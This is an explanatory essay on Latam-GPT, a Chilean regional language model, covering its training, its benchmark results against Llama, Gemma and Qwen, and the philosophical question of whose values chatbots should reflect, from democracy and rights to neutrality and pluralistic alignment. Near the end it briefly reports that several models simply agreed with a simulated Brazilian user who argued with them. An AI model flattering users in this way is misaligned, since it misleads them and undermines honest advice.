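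CENIA first trained the model on about 297 billion tokens (fragments of words) of additional text, according to the model card on Hugging Face. The text covers 20 countries and subjects from food and dialects to politics and economics. Llama had already been trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so this text added only about 2 percent.

Much of this text comes from institutions. Florez lists universities, national libraries and congresses as sources, and Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) mentions court decisions from Buenos Aires and school textbooks from Colombia. These documents contain many regional facts but are a poor sample of public opinion. A model that learned political views from congressional debates would reflect those of legislators, whom few Peruvians trust. CENIA also filled gaps with synthetic text, according to bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches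 Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*, and that text may reflect the leanings of the model that generated it.

CENIA next trained the model on example answers in Spanish, Portuguese and English. According to the model card, these were meant to improve conversation and instruction following, but the card does not list who wrote them. It is therefore unknown whose preferences shaped the way Latam-GPT talks to users. If a company's chatbot wrote the examples, Latam-GPT may have learned that chatbot's way of handling contested subjects, as other models did from conversations with GPT-3.5.

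Florez also lists a stage of preference training, but in July 2026 Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page offered only the version trained on example answers and a small text classifier. Because CENIA started from Llama's base model, the public version also lacks the preference training that Meta gave its own chat version. If Latam-GPT leaned the way other chatbots do, raters' choices could not be the direct cause.

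CENIA released the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, on 1 June 2026. In October, it signed a two-year agreement with Microsoft that includes $250,000 in cloud computing credits, to be used by February 2027. TeleSemana (2026) notes that these steps have not yet produced a finished application for companies or the public. The answers that most Latin Americans get still come from foreign models.

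### Gains on regional questions and losses elsewhere

Latam-GPT's weights came without test results, so *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* (Araujo, 2026) independently evaluated the model in Spanish. The evaluation included two tests from the Latam-GPT project. The first, CHOCLO, has 104,847 questions about food, plants and animals, geography, traditions and public figures. CENIA built it from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. The second, Trueque, is smaller and draws on questions that Latin American users asked a live chatbot over six months. For both, GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

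| Test | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional knowledge) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (regional knowledge, 500 questions) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 51.2 | 50.4 | – | 52.0 |

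Llama 3.1 70B Instruct is Meta's own chat version of the base model that CENIA used, which makes it the closest available comparison. (Araujo set aside Gemma's HeadQA score as an error in the evaluation.)

Latam-GPT answers about 2,000 more CHOCLO questions correctly than Llama. The test has so many questions that chance in which ones were chosen can't explain the lead. But the gain is still small, and some of it could come from overlap between the training text and the questions, since the same project produced both the model and the test.

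Latam-GPT's lead over Llama on Trueque is 13 answers out of 500, which could easily be chance. Gemma, a newer Google model less than half the size, got 64 more right than Latam-GPT. Araujo argues that newer models do badly on CHOCLO because their training data lacked the relevant facts. That fits CHOCLO, since many of its questions concern obscure subjects. But the Trueque results suggest that a strong general model may already be better than Latam-GPT at answering the questions people in the region actually ask.

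Latam-GPT's losses are larger. It scored almost 16 points below Llama on academic subjects and ten points below it on mathematics. Araujo suspects catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns from new text. This is consistent with Florez's own figures, which show accuracy on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, falling from 73 to 63 percent during continued training. The team experimented with mixing science and mathematics text back in.

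How much of the final gap arose at that stage is uncertain, because Meta and CENIA also used different example answers and CENIA has not released the version of its model from before it added its own answers. The same uncertainty would affect any comparison of the two models' opinions.

### Knowledge of a region and the values of its people

Getting facts about Latin America right doesn't ensure that a model reflects the range of opinion there. Whether the *memela* is a traditional dish of Puebla has one right answer regardless of what Mexicans think, but whether a president may close Congress is a matter of opinion. A model could answer every CHOCLO question correctly and still tell every user in Lima that a president may not close Congress, even though 44.6 percent of Peruvians surveyed in 2021 said one may. A program containing no facts about Peru could match that survey result by answering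 yes at random 44.6 percent of the time.

More Peruvian text might help a model predict Peruvian opinion, or answer as a Peruvian on request, without changing its default answers. It could also change the model's values, but the little evidence available does not suggest that regional text does so reliably. AceGPT, which was trained further on Arabic text, did not move towards Arab values. Researchers did bring two Qwen models closer to Brazilian survey answers, but they used data collected about values.

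### What the regional tests measure

Like CHOCLO, LatamQA is a large test built on Wikidata. It has more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about 20 Latin American countries. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), who introduce it in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, began with Wikipedia's category pages for each country's culture and followed the links to subcategories. A sociologist removed irrelevant categories, and a classifier filtered the articles. One of OpenAI's open models then wrote a question about each article, with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones.

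Every model tested did better on questions about Spain than on questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America. The table gives the percentage of questions that four of them answered correctly in Spanish.

| Model | Latin America | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.8 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.5 | 88.0 |
| PatagonIA | 82.0 | 86.9 |
| Mistral Large | 85.4 | 87.6 |

PatagonIA is a Chilean model specialised in Chilean Spanish, but it too scored higher on Spain than on Latin America. On Latin America, it did about as well as GPT-4.1 mini and slightly worse than Mistral Medium (83.9), both medium-sized general models. Karmim and colleagues list Latam-GPT in their results but had no scores for it yet.

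Part of the gap may come from how the articles were collected. The collection followed links down five levels for Latin American countries but only three for Spain, which had far more articles to begin with. Articles nearer the top probably cover better-known subjects, so the questions about Spain may be easier. The regional average is also weak evidence about small countries, since the dataset draws on 4,893 articles about Mexico and 180 about Honduras.

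Karmim and colleagues say they test factual knowledge, whereas earlier datasets mostly covered norms and social practices. Their questions include what a *machi* (a Mapuche healer) does and on which day of the month Argentines eat *ñoquis*. Correct answers to both would not show what values a model expresses about the importance of God or the authority of parents.

Prompting in Spanish rather than English also seems to affect factual accuracy and agreement with public opinion differently. GPT-4.1 mini answered 81.5 percent of the Latin American questions correctly in Spanish and 78.2 percent in English. In the earlier opinion tests, switching to Spanish made GPT-5's answers slightly less like those of Chileans and Uruguayans. The models and tasks differ, and the English questions were machine translations, so the contrast is only suggestive.

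Stereotypes might seem closer to values. For *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) gathered 4,789 associations between a nationality and an attribute, such as Uruguayans and hospitality or Germans and rigid thinking. The 83 participants, from 15 countries, joined a workshop or an online hackathon. They rated associations and could add new ones, which the system then showed to others.

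Participants rated the statement "This is a known association in my region" from 1 to 5. The ratings measure how familiar a stereotype is rather than how many people believe it, so someone who considers a stereotype false and offensive should still give it a 5 if everyone has heard it. Familiarity was also hard to measure neutrally. Participants gave positive attributes of their own country an average of 4.27 and negative ones 3.51, while the positive and negative averages for other countries were nearly equal. The participants were also not representative of the public, since 92 percent said they could read and write English.

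Ivetta and colleagues then asked models which country went with each attribute and offered "unknown" as an option. They scored the answers with a standard formula:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped choices − 1)

Accuracy here is the share of questions the model answers with "unknown", which counts as correct. The share of stereotyped choices covers only the questions where it names a country. A model that answers "unknown" 40 percent of the time and picks the stereotyped country in 85 percent of its other answers scores 0.6 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.42. GPT-5.2 scored 0.41 on LACES, compared with 0.12 on SeeGULL, a worldwide set of stereotypes, and 0.02 on BBQ, an older test centred on the United States. Asking it to remove bias from its first answer cut its LACES score to 0.13.

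Developers have evidently done less about stereotypes familiar in Latin America than about those familiar in the United States. But the LACES score also mixes prejudice with knowledge. The dataset includes Chile and *piscola*, a Chilean drink, so a model that correctly links them appears to be penalized for bias. More regional training text could therefore raise a model's CHOCLO score and worsen its LACES score without changing its values. A model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect LACES score, regardless of what it told users about abortion or strong leaders.

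### The missing comparison with surveys

A small experiment came closer to training a model on what Latin Americans think. Mora-Reyes, Drewyor and Reyes-Angulo (2025), in *Advancing Equitable AI*, took 54 questions from Reddit on subjects such as corruption and colonisation, and collected answers from 12 Latin Americans aged 18 to 35. They then trained a small Mistral model on those answers. Its "cultural expressiveness" rose from 0.49 to 0.70 on this measure:

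expressiveness = 0.3 × regional keywords + 0.3 × (1 − difference in tone) + 0.4 × similarity in meaning

Before the training, the 12 people's answers about corruption were mostly very negative, while ChatGPT's were overwhelmingly positive. ChatGPT's answers therefore did not fully reflect how these people see corruption.

The rise in the score is harder to interpret. The model had trained on answers to the same questions, so it may partly have memorised them. The score also increases when an answer mentions regional keywords, which ChatGPT did far more often than the Latin Americans. And 12 young people recruited online cannot represent the public of any country, let alone the region.

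A proper comparison for Latam-GPT would be fairly simple because its weights are public. Researchers could put the same WVS questions to Llama's base model, Meta's chat version and Latam-GPT without naming a country, then measure how far each model's answers are from those of the public in Peru, Chile and the United States. With 144 questions and the roughly 100 repetitions that Libovický recommends, each model would give about 14,400 answers. If CENIA also released the version saved between Latam-GPT's two training stages, researchers could tell whether the regional text or the example answers had shifted its responses.

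### The case for a regional model

Supporters of Latam-GPT promise more than better factual knowledge of the region. According to Buenos Aires Times' *Latam-GPT* (2026), the project aims to combat "prejudices" and stop depictions of Latin America from always looking the same. Supporters also point out that Spanish makes up about 4 percent of the data used to train large models, and Portuguese about 2 percent. CENIA's Rodrigo Durán also makes a case for expertise, telling WINK News that "you cannot regulate something that is not understood".

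Florez argues that whoever owns a model decides how to fine-tune it, what to censor, what to charge and when to withdraw it, and that owners outside the region currently make almost all of these decisions.

Critics doubt that LatamGPT can keep up. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* contrasts the project's initial funding of about $550,000 with the billions that American and Chinese companies spend, and argues that those companies could adapt their own models to the region at little extra cost. Brookings warns that a model adapted from another inherits the cultural biases of the original. In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo suggests that the regional text and tests may be more valuable than the model, because they won't go out of date as quickly and any developer can use them.

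These objections apply most strongly to knowledge. A large company could add regional facts cheaply, and Gemma's result on Trueque suggests it may not always need to. But the company would still choose the example answers and write the rules for contested subjects. If those choices shape a model's values more than the text it was first trained on, Florez's question about who makes them is a better reason to build a regional model than any score on CHOCLO.

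Making the decisions in Santiago would not by itself give the Latin American public a say in them. CENIA's partners are institutions, and a Guatemalan farmer has no obvious way to influence the example answers they use. The model card lists only Spanish, Portuguese and English as supported languages, although Araujo reports that the training text includes Indigenous languages. CENIA's general manager told Brookings that representing the region's full diversity "will likely take at least a decade".

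## Whether a model ought to mirror public values

CENIA could train Latam-GPT on survey answers to make it match public opinion, but that doesn't settle whether it should. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) distinguishes research that describes the values models express from research that prescribes which values they ought to have. Nearly all the measurement done so far in Latin America is descriptive.

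In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that data about what people do or believe cannot settle what an AI system ought to do, because people can be mistaken. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's point that people with few opportunities may reconcile themselves to having little. A survey in a poor district may therefore understate what its residents would want if they thought they could get it. People also have preferences about how others live, such as whom they sleep with, and counting these automatically could restrict others' freedom. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since earlier generations accepted serious injustices.

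Public opinion is still relevant. Political philosophers have long disagreed about how much it should count, and their main positions imply different rules for a chatbot. Most of them wrote about governments, though, so their arguments may not fully apply to chatbots.

### A say for the people affected

One position is that people are free and equal, and that those who live under a rule have a claim to help make it. Because they will keep disagreeing, they need a fair procedure for deciding. In *On the Conflictive Relationship between Fundamental Rights and Democracy*, the Argentine legal scholar Roberto Gargarella (2026) defends this view of law and extends it to rights, seeing them as a product of collective reflection. Gabriel suggests that voting and public discussion could give an AI model's principles legitimacy, meaning that people would have actively endorsed them.

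Copying survey answers would not make a model's values democratically legitimate. Gargarella (2015), in *Democracy and Rights in Gelman v. Uruguay*, judges a law's democratic legitimacy by how many people it included and how fully they debated it. By that standard, a survey of a thousand Peruvians is not a democratic decision. The respondents also answered questions about presidents, not chatbots. A person can approve of a president closing Congress and still not want a foreign company's chatbot to recommend it to others.

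Holding a vote on the chatbot's behaviour would be closer to the ideal, but the result might depend on how the organisers arranged it. Suppose a country has three equally large groups with these preferences about how a chatbot should discuss abortion:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defend legal access | Present both sides | Oppose legal access |
| B | Present both sides | Oppose legal access | Defend legal access |
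| C | Oppose legal access | Defend legal access | Present both sides |

Group C dislikes evasion even more than disagreement, so it ranks presenting both sides last. Two thirds of the country would rather have the chatbot defend access than present both sides, two thirds prefer presenting both sides to opposing access, and two thirds prefer opposing access to defending it. If the organisers hold a vote between two options and then set the winner against the third, whichever option they left for the second vote always wins.

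The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Kenneth Arrow later proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of mild conditions. Gabriel therefore expects procedures to be imperfect, but still thinks people could compare competing proposals through democratic debate. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also accepts fair procedures as a way to manage disagreement, but argues that they do not remove other causes of misalignment.

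### Rights that a majority cannot remove

The Italian jurist Luigi Ferrajoli, whom Gargarella describes as highly influential in Latin America, holds that fundamental rights belong to a "sphere of the undecidable", where even a unanimous vote cannot remove them. The premise is that each person has claims that no benefit to others can outweigh. A right would also be of little use if a majority could abolish it, since people need rights most when the majority is against them. The Argentine philosopher Ernesto Garzón Valdés called this sphere the "forbidden preserve", and the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trump cards.

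Gabriel considers human rights a promising basis for AI because people from African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions support them for their own reasons. Latin American governments have endorsed this approach in declarations. In the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), ministers from across the region committed to AI based on human rights, the rule of law and democracy. The *Declaración de Santiago* calls human rights law a universally accepted framework that also respects and represents ideological and religious differences. A developer can often uphold human rights and represent these differences, but not when a majority's convictions oppose a right.

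Gabriel points out that human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of an AI system. A chatbot does not violate anyone's rights by telling a user in Lima that a president may close Congress, but it may well contribute to a violation if it helps a ministry list people to detain without trial. Human rights are therefore more useful for deciding which tasks a model should refuse than which opinions it should express.

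### Uruguayan voters and the Inter-American Court

Latin America has its own institutions for protecting rights, and they sometimes overrule voters. In 1986, Uruguay's Congress passed an amnesty for grave crimes committed under the military dictatorship. Citizens forced a referendum on the law in 1989, and 58 percent voted to keep it. In a second vote in October 2009, about 48 percent supported annulling it, too few for the measure to pass.

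The Inter-American Court of Human Rights nevertheless ruled in *Gelman v. Uruguay* (2011) that the amnesty had no legal effect. The case concerned the forced disappearance of María Claudia García Iruretagoyena de Gelman and the kidnapping of her daughter, Macarena. The Court held that public approval of the law "does not automatically or by itself grant legitimacy" under international law, because the problem was what the law did, not how Uruguay had adopted it.

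Gargarella objects that the Court treated very different amnesties alike. Argentina's military rulers had pardoned themselves. In Peru, President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress, and its replacement approved an amnesty for his regime. Argentina's elected government later passed pardon laws under pressure from mutinous soldiers. Uruguay's amnesty had far more democratic support than any of these. Gargarella adds that the treaty article the Court relied on does not mention a duty to punish, and that the judges settle their disagreements about rights by majority vote.

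Víctor Abramovich, a former vice-president of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, replies that the region's countries also chose democratically to join the treaty. Gargarella answers that creating a court opens a debate about its powers rather than ending it. The argument from democracy has another weakness in this case, because the people the dictatorship killed could not vote on whether to pardon their killers. The ruling did not end the dispute in practice, and *From Cautious Optimism to Backlash* describes how Uruguay's initial progress in carrying it out unravelled.

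A chatbot that mirrored the 2009 vote would give almost evenly split answers on the amnesty, while one that followed the Court would always reject it. The second chatbot would match Uruguayan opinion less closely, but its norm would come from a Latin American court interpreting a treaty that Uruguay had joined. Disagreement with the public therefore doesn't prove that a model's values are foreign to the region.

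The case also supports the argument in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) that a general principle does not determine how it applies in particular cases. A developer who told a model to respect human rights would still have to decide, as the judges did, what those rights require.

### Describing the views and taking no side

The philosophical case for a neutral chatbot owes most to John Rawls, although he was writing about states. He argued that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about how to live, and that a democracy's public idea of justice should be as independent as possible of controversial religious and philosophical doctrines. A similar argument suggests that a company's chatbot advising millions of people who hold such doctrines should explain their views and let them decide. *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes that models can restate a conflict from several perspectives,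 and warns of "alignment-induced consensus". But it calls for a procedure that separates legitimate pluralism from preventable harm, so it does not recommend neutrality about everything.

A Rawlsian state is neutral between Catholicism and atheism, but not about whether citizens should have basic liberties. A developer who wants a model to be neutral in this way must first decide which disagreements are reasonable, and people may disagree about that too.

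The developer must also decide how much space each view gets. If space is given according to popularity, the views of small Indigenous communities will almost disappear. If it depends on the strength of the arguments, someone has to judge them. Current models aren't reliably neutral even when asked to be, as shown by the uneven help they gave the two sides on gender and immigration.

### Giving the best-supported answer

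Others think that moral questions can have better and worse answers, and that argument and evidence bear on them more than popularity does. On this view, a good adviser gives the best-supported answer even if most people reject it. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill has not proposed this as a rule for chatbots, but has worked on how someone who is unsure which moral theory is right should act. A common method is to assign each theory a probability and weigh what is at stake if it is true:

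expected wrong of an option = sum over theories of (probability of the theory × how wrong the option is if the theory is true)

Suppose an adviser is 70 percent confident in a theory on which banning abortion is a wrong of size 10 and allowing it is no wrong. The other 30 percent goes to a theory on which allowing abortion is a wrong of size 30 and banning it is no wrong. The expected wrong is 7 for a ban and 9 for legal access, so minimising expected wrong favours a ban that the adviser thinks is probably mistaken. If the second theory's wrong has size 20, the expected wrong of legal access falls to 6 and the recommendation reverses. The result depends on measuring both wrongs on one scale, which the theories don't provide. For such cases, MacAskill suggests a vote among the theories, weighted by their probabilities, but this has some of the same difficulties as a vote among people.

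Gabriel objects on political grounds. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could probably not convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them. Gargarella finds an early example of this attitude in Alexander Hamilton, a framer of the United States Constitution, who wrote that people who fail to recognise certain primary truths must have defective perception or be influenced by interest, passion or prejudice. A company that treated every Latin American disagreement with its chatbot as a bias to correct would be reasoning the same way.

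The objection is much weaker on questions of fact. Whether murders fell after a president took emergency powers does not depend on what Peruvians or Californians believe.

### A strong leader and a divided country

The positions can be compared on two questions a user might ask. One is whether the president should bypass Congress to fight crime. The other is whether abortion should be legal, asked in a country where opinion on it is divided.

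| What guides the model | Bypassing Congress | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| A public say | Defend the institutions in which people debate and decide | Follow the approach that the public has adopted after debate |
| Rights | Oppose it if it threatens basic liberties, however popular it is | Depends on whose rights count and how courts interpret them |
| No side | Explain the case for and against | Explain the case for and against |
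| Best-supported answer | Say which course the evidence and arguments favour | Say which position is stronger, and how certain that is |

Ferrajoli and Gargarella would usually agree about the strong leader. Ferrajoli would not let a majority's fear of crime override personal liberty. Gargarella gives very little democratic weight to what Fujimori's government did after dissolving Congress, because that government had severely restricted civil and political rights. They would disagree if a country granted its president exceptional powers in a free referendum after long debate, because only Gargarella would then have a reason to defer to the voters.

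Regional law on this point is not fully settled. The American Convention on Human Rights contains no explicit right to democracy, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Question of Democracy Before the Inter-American Court* (2026), and in 2024 Guatemala asked the Court to clarify democracy's legal status. On 23 October 2026, Lacerda (2026), in *Corte IDH pode tornar a democracia um direito humano*, still wrote that the Court's opinion could make democracy a human right. In a concurring opinion on a Venezuelan election, published by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2026), a judge wrote that there is no democracy without elections, but that elections need minimum guarantees. On that reasoning, winning an election does not settle whether a leader may ignore everyone else.

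Strict neutrality is the worst approach in this case, because presenting the closing of Congress as one of two equally acceptable options would treat the constitution as optional. But a chatbot that only condemned the idea would not explain why 47 percent of Peruvians accept it. A chatbot could fairly describe their fear of crime and distrust of Congress and still state plainly what the constitution allows.

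Appealing to rights does not settle the abortion debate, because both sides do it. Article 4 of the American Convention protects life "in general, from the moment of conception". In *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012), a case about in vitro fertilisation, the Inter-American Court held that this protection increases gradually and must be balanced against other rights. Many Latin Americans reject that reading. This is the kind of persistent, reasonable disagreement about rights that Gargarella thinks citizens should settle by debating and voting.

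Neutrality is much easier to defend here. Gabriel also uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. People who didn't know whether they would be a devout grandmother or a pregnant student might well want a chatbot to state the law and the medical facts accurately without pressing either to change her mind. They would have less reason to accept neutrality if it meant withholding information the student needed for her health.

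All four positions require accuracy about the law, the evidence and what the public thinks. None supports a chatbot that agrees with whoever is talking to it, as several models did when a simulated Brazilian user argued with them. None requires a model to split its answers on closing Congress in the same proportions as Peruvians do, although a perfect alignment score would require this.

### What "imported" leaves out

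So far, "imported" has meant only that a model's answers are closer to another public's opinions than to the local public's. The word also sounds like an accusation, and Latin American scholars have made a serious argument for it. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used the term "coloniality of power" for hierarchies of race and knowledge that outlasted colonial rule. In 2019, the Mexican scholar Paola Ricaurte applied the term to data technologies, arguing that they impose dominant ways of knowing and deny others. Gabriel cites Ricaurte's article for the concern that AI may already be a means of domination.

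Dependence on foreign technology makes the concern more practical, and Florez gave ownership as one reason for Latam-GPT. The region has also had little part in writing AI ethics guidelines. Gabriel reports a review of 84 sets that found South and Central America underrepresented. A declaration at a 2023 meeting of the region's AI researchers called for AI that reflects Latin America's particularities and problems (Fundación Vía Libre, 2023).

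Latin American values have mixed local and foreign sources for centuries. Gargarella traces the region's constitutional idea of natural rights to the English philosopher John Locke. But Mexico put social rights into its constitution after the revolution that began in 1910, in response to its own extreme injustices. Latin American proposals were also early models for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so a chatbot that defends those rights to a Mexican may be defending ideas the region helped create.

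The Uruguayan amnesty shows how hard it is to separate local values from imported ones. Six days before the 2009 vote, Uruguay's supreme court ruled against the amnesty law in a separate case and quoted Ferrajoli, an Italian. Gargarella, an Argentine, defends the voters with arguments from Jeremy Waldron, who was born in New Zealand. Neither side's view is purely local, and both have long been part of Latin American debate.

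This reply doesn't fully answer the colonial argument, because conquest was not a free exchange of ideas and many Indigenous people had no chance to refuse the values that came with it. But the reply does suggest that a value's origin matters less than whether people can question and change it. Mexicans could rewrite their constitution, while a Guatemalan cannot amend the rules that a Californian company gives its chatbot and often cannot read the guidelines its raters followed. The colonial argument is therefore stronger as a complaint about control than as one about foreign ideas.

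### Relativism and universalism

Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a society or a person. It doesn't settle whether a chatbot in Guatemala should mirror Guatemalan values. If relativism is true, there is no higher standard for the chatbot to apply, but it is still unclear which society's standards are relevant. A user there may belong to a nation, a K'iche' community and an evangelical church, each with different standards. Where the public is divided, as on abortion, there may be no shared standard to mirror.

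Relativism doesn't oblige outsiders to respect local standards, because a rule that everyone must respect them would itself be a universal standard. Gabriel rejects what he calls a naive form of cultural relativism, which holds that whoever governs a territory has the right to decide how AI is used there. Some widely supported practices are oppressive, and he thinks developers may need to build in limits against them.

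Universalism is the view that some moral claims are true for everyone, whatever their society believes. If it is correct, a chatbot can be right when most of the public is wrong, but this doesn't show that the chatbot is right, or that its developer is entitled to act as if it were. A universalist may even want Peruvians to set the rules for chatbots used in Peru, because she thinks all people have a right to govern themselves.

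Gabriel argues that the dispute about whether values are objective matters less for AI than it seems, because developers can only align a model with beliefs about value. They still have to choose whose beliefs, and by what process. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes standards that people with different values could agree on, and predicts that this will be far easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. A relativist and a universalist in Lima could both accept a rule that chatbots must state accurately what Peru's constitution says about closing Congress. They would find it harder to agree on a rule for abortion, though they might accept one that bars the chatbot from pressuring a user who has asked only for information.

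## Training on people who disagree

Suppose a region consists of two equally large groups, and a policy has the support of 80 percent of people in one group and 20 percent in the other. Half the region then supports the policy, so a model that answers yes half the time to everyone matches the region exactly but is off by 30 points for each group. Its alignment score is 1 with the region and 0.70 with each group.

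The total spread of opinion, p(1 − p), doesn't reveal this flattening either, because it is 0.25 for both the region and the model. In the region, 0.16 of that comes from disagreement within the groups and 0.09 from the difference between them, while the model's answers vary at random, regardless of who is asking. Researchers therefore have to measure error group by group.

They also have to measure how much answers vary, because a model that always chose the middle option could match every group's average and still miss the disagreement within each group.

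A better default answer can't solve the problem in the first example. A chatbot that has no information about its users answers yes equally often to both groups. If it answers yes 50 percent of the time, it misses each group by 30 points, and if it answers yes 70 percent of the time, it misses one by 10 and the other by 50. The average error is 30 points at any rate between 20 and 80 percent. To do better, the model must either include more than one view in a reply or have information about which view the user wants.

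### What a pluralistic model would do

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism for a model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever standpoint the user requests. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a stated population does.

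In late 2025, 65 percent of Peruvians agreed that their government should adopt strong policies to reduce income inequality, 18 percent disagreed, and 17 percent did neither. If a user in Lima asks whether the government should adopt such policies, the three forms lead to different replies.

| Form of pluralism | Reply to the user in Lima |
|---|---|
| Overton | One reply with the case for strong policies, the case against them and the case for milder ones |
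| Steerable | The case that a trade unionist or a shop owner would make, if the user asks for it |
| Distributional | A reply in favour in 65 of 100 conversations, against in 18 and undecided in 17 |

Distributional pluralism suits a researcher testing a survey, but it is a poor way to advise people because chance would decide whether a user hears the objections to a policy. The developer also has to choose which population the model should match, and Peru's distribution of opinions differs from the region's. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer first restricted it to reasonable answers.

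Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A developer who required at least 15 percent support would include the view of Peruvians who oppose strong policies, but one who required 20 percent would exclude it.

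A reply that gives all views equal weight can also create a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that models struggled to do this in 2024. A model would also have to distinguish support from certainty, since a tax's popularity doesn't show whether it would reduce inequality.

Steerable pluralism lets the user choose the standpoint a model answers from, but the developer still decides which standpoints to allow. Broad labels are also risky because "Answer as a Peruvian" covers both the 65 percent and the 18 percent.

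A single chatbot could present a range of views by default and take one standpoint on request. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several views, whereas an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used separate models for different communities and another model to merge their answers.

### Giving raters something to disagree about

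To learn what different people prefer, developers have to show them answers that differ. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, when models wrote four answers to the same request independently, a devout rater would usually have had no traditional answer to choose.

Making the model choose its words more randomly did not reliably produce a wider range of values. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's answers began with "Of course!" and asked nearly the same question.

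Zhang and colleagues then asked a model to write all four answers at once and to make them "represent diverse values", without naming any values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. GPT-4o now varied its replies to the procrastinator, treating the chat as a needed break in one and suggesting just five minutes of work on the task in another. On average across the models, the share of four-answer sets that included a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share that included a survival-oriented answer rose from 30 to 53 percent.

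The researchers tested whether this variety helps training. They took opening requests from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, and built three versions. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B wrote four independent answers to each request. The second kept PRISM's original answers, from 21 models. In the third, Llama wrote four deliberately varied answers.

A judge based on GPT-4o then chose the answer in each set that best expressed particular values, such as traditional ones. The researchers trained models on these choices and had the same judge compare their new answers with those of the untrained model. A win rate of 50 percent means training had no effect. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B after training on the chosen answers and then on pairs of chosen and rejected ones.

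| Value the training favoured | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Llama models learned the values far better from varied answers by one model than from independent answers by 21 models. The varied answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 combinations of two model sizes, four methods and four values. The exception was the smaller model given ten survival-oriented examples in its prompt, which won only 43 percent of comparisons.

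These gains show that a model can learn a preference once the data contain it. They don't show that people would like the resulting answers, because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two dimensions of values. Each trained model favoured one value, so none was pluralistic, and the researchers do not recommend releasing such models. Their method provides a starting point for a pluralistic model, but a developer still has to decide how to use it.

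### The Brazilian part of Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, India and Brazil. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The 703 Brazilians make up about a fifth of the contributors. If they made as many comparisons as the average contributor, they made about 45,500 in total. PRISM, by contrast, drew more than 40 percent of its participants from the United States and Britain, according to *PLURAL*.

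The Brazilian contributors were not typical of the country. About 74 percent had a post-secondary degree or had gone on to graduate study, and only 8 percent were aged 55 or over. Thirty-six percent placed themselves on the left and 20 percent on the right. A smaller set of 575 Brazilians is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or politics. All contributors also had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and they had to explain their choices in English.

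The dataset is weakest on the subjects where Latin Americans' political disagreements matter most. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same answers. But the instructions for generating these prompts excluded politics and human rights. Contributors could raise politics in their own prompts, though few others would have judged the same answers.

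That may be one reason why training a small Llama model on Community Alignment brought it no closer to Brazilian values in *PLURAL*, though it moved moderately closer to India's. The test compared the model with scores from GLOBE, a study of values among middle managers in 62 societies. The choice of test could also explain the result, since managers' values may differ from those of the dataset's contributors.

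### Learning each group's preferences separately

Pooling everyone's choices can hide disagreements even in good data. In the example of two equal groups, suppose that raters choose between a reply supporting the policy and one opposing it, and that 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other choose the supporting reply. The pooled choices split evenly, so the Bradley–Terry method gives both replies the same reward, which does not push the model towards either. If each group has a separate reward, the supporting reply's reward is 1.39 higher than the opposing reply's for one group and 1.39 lower for the other.

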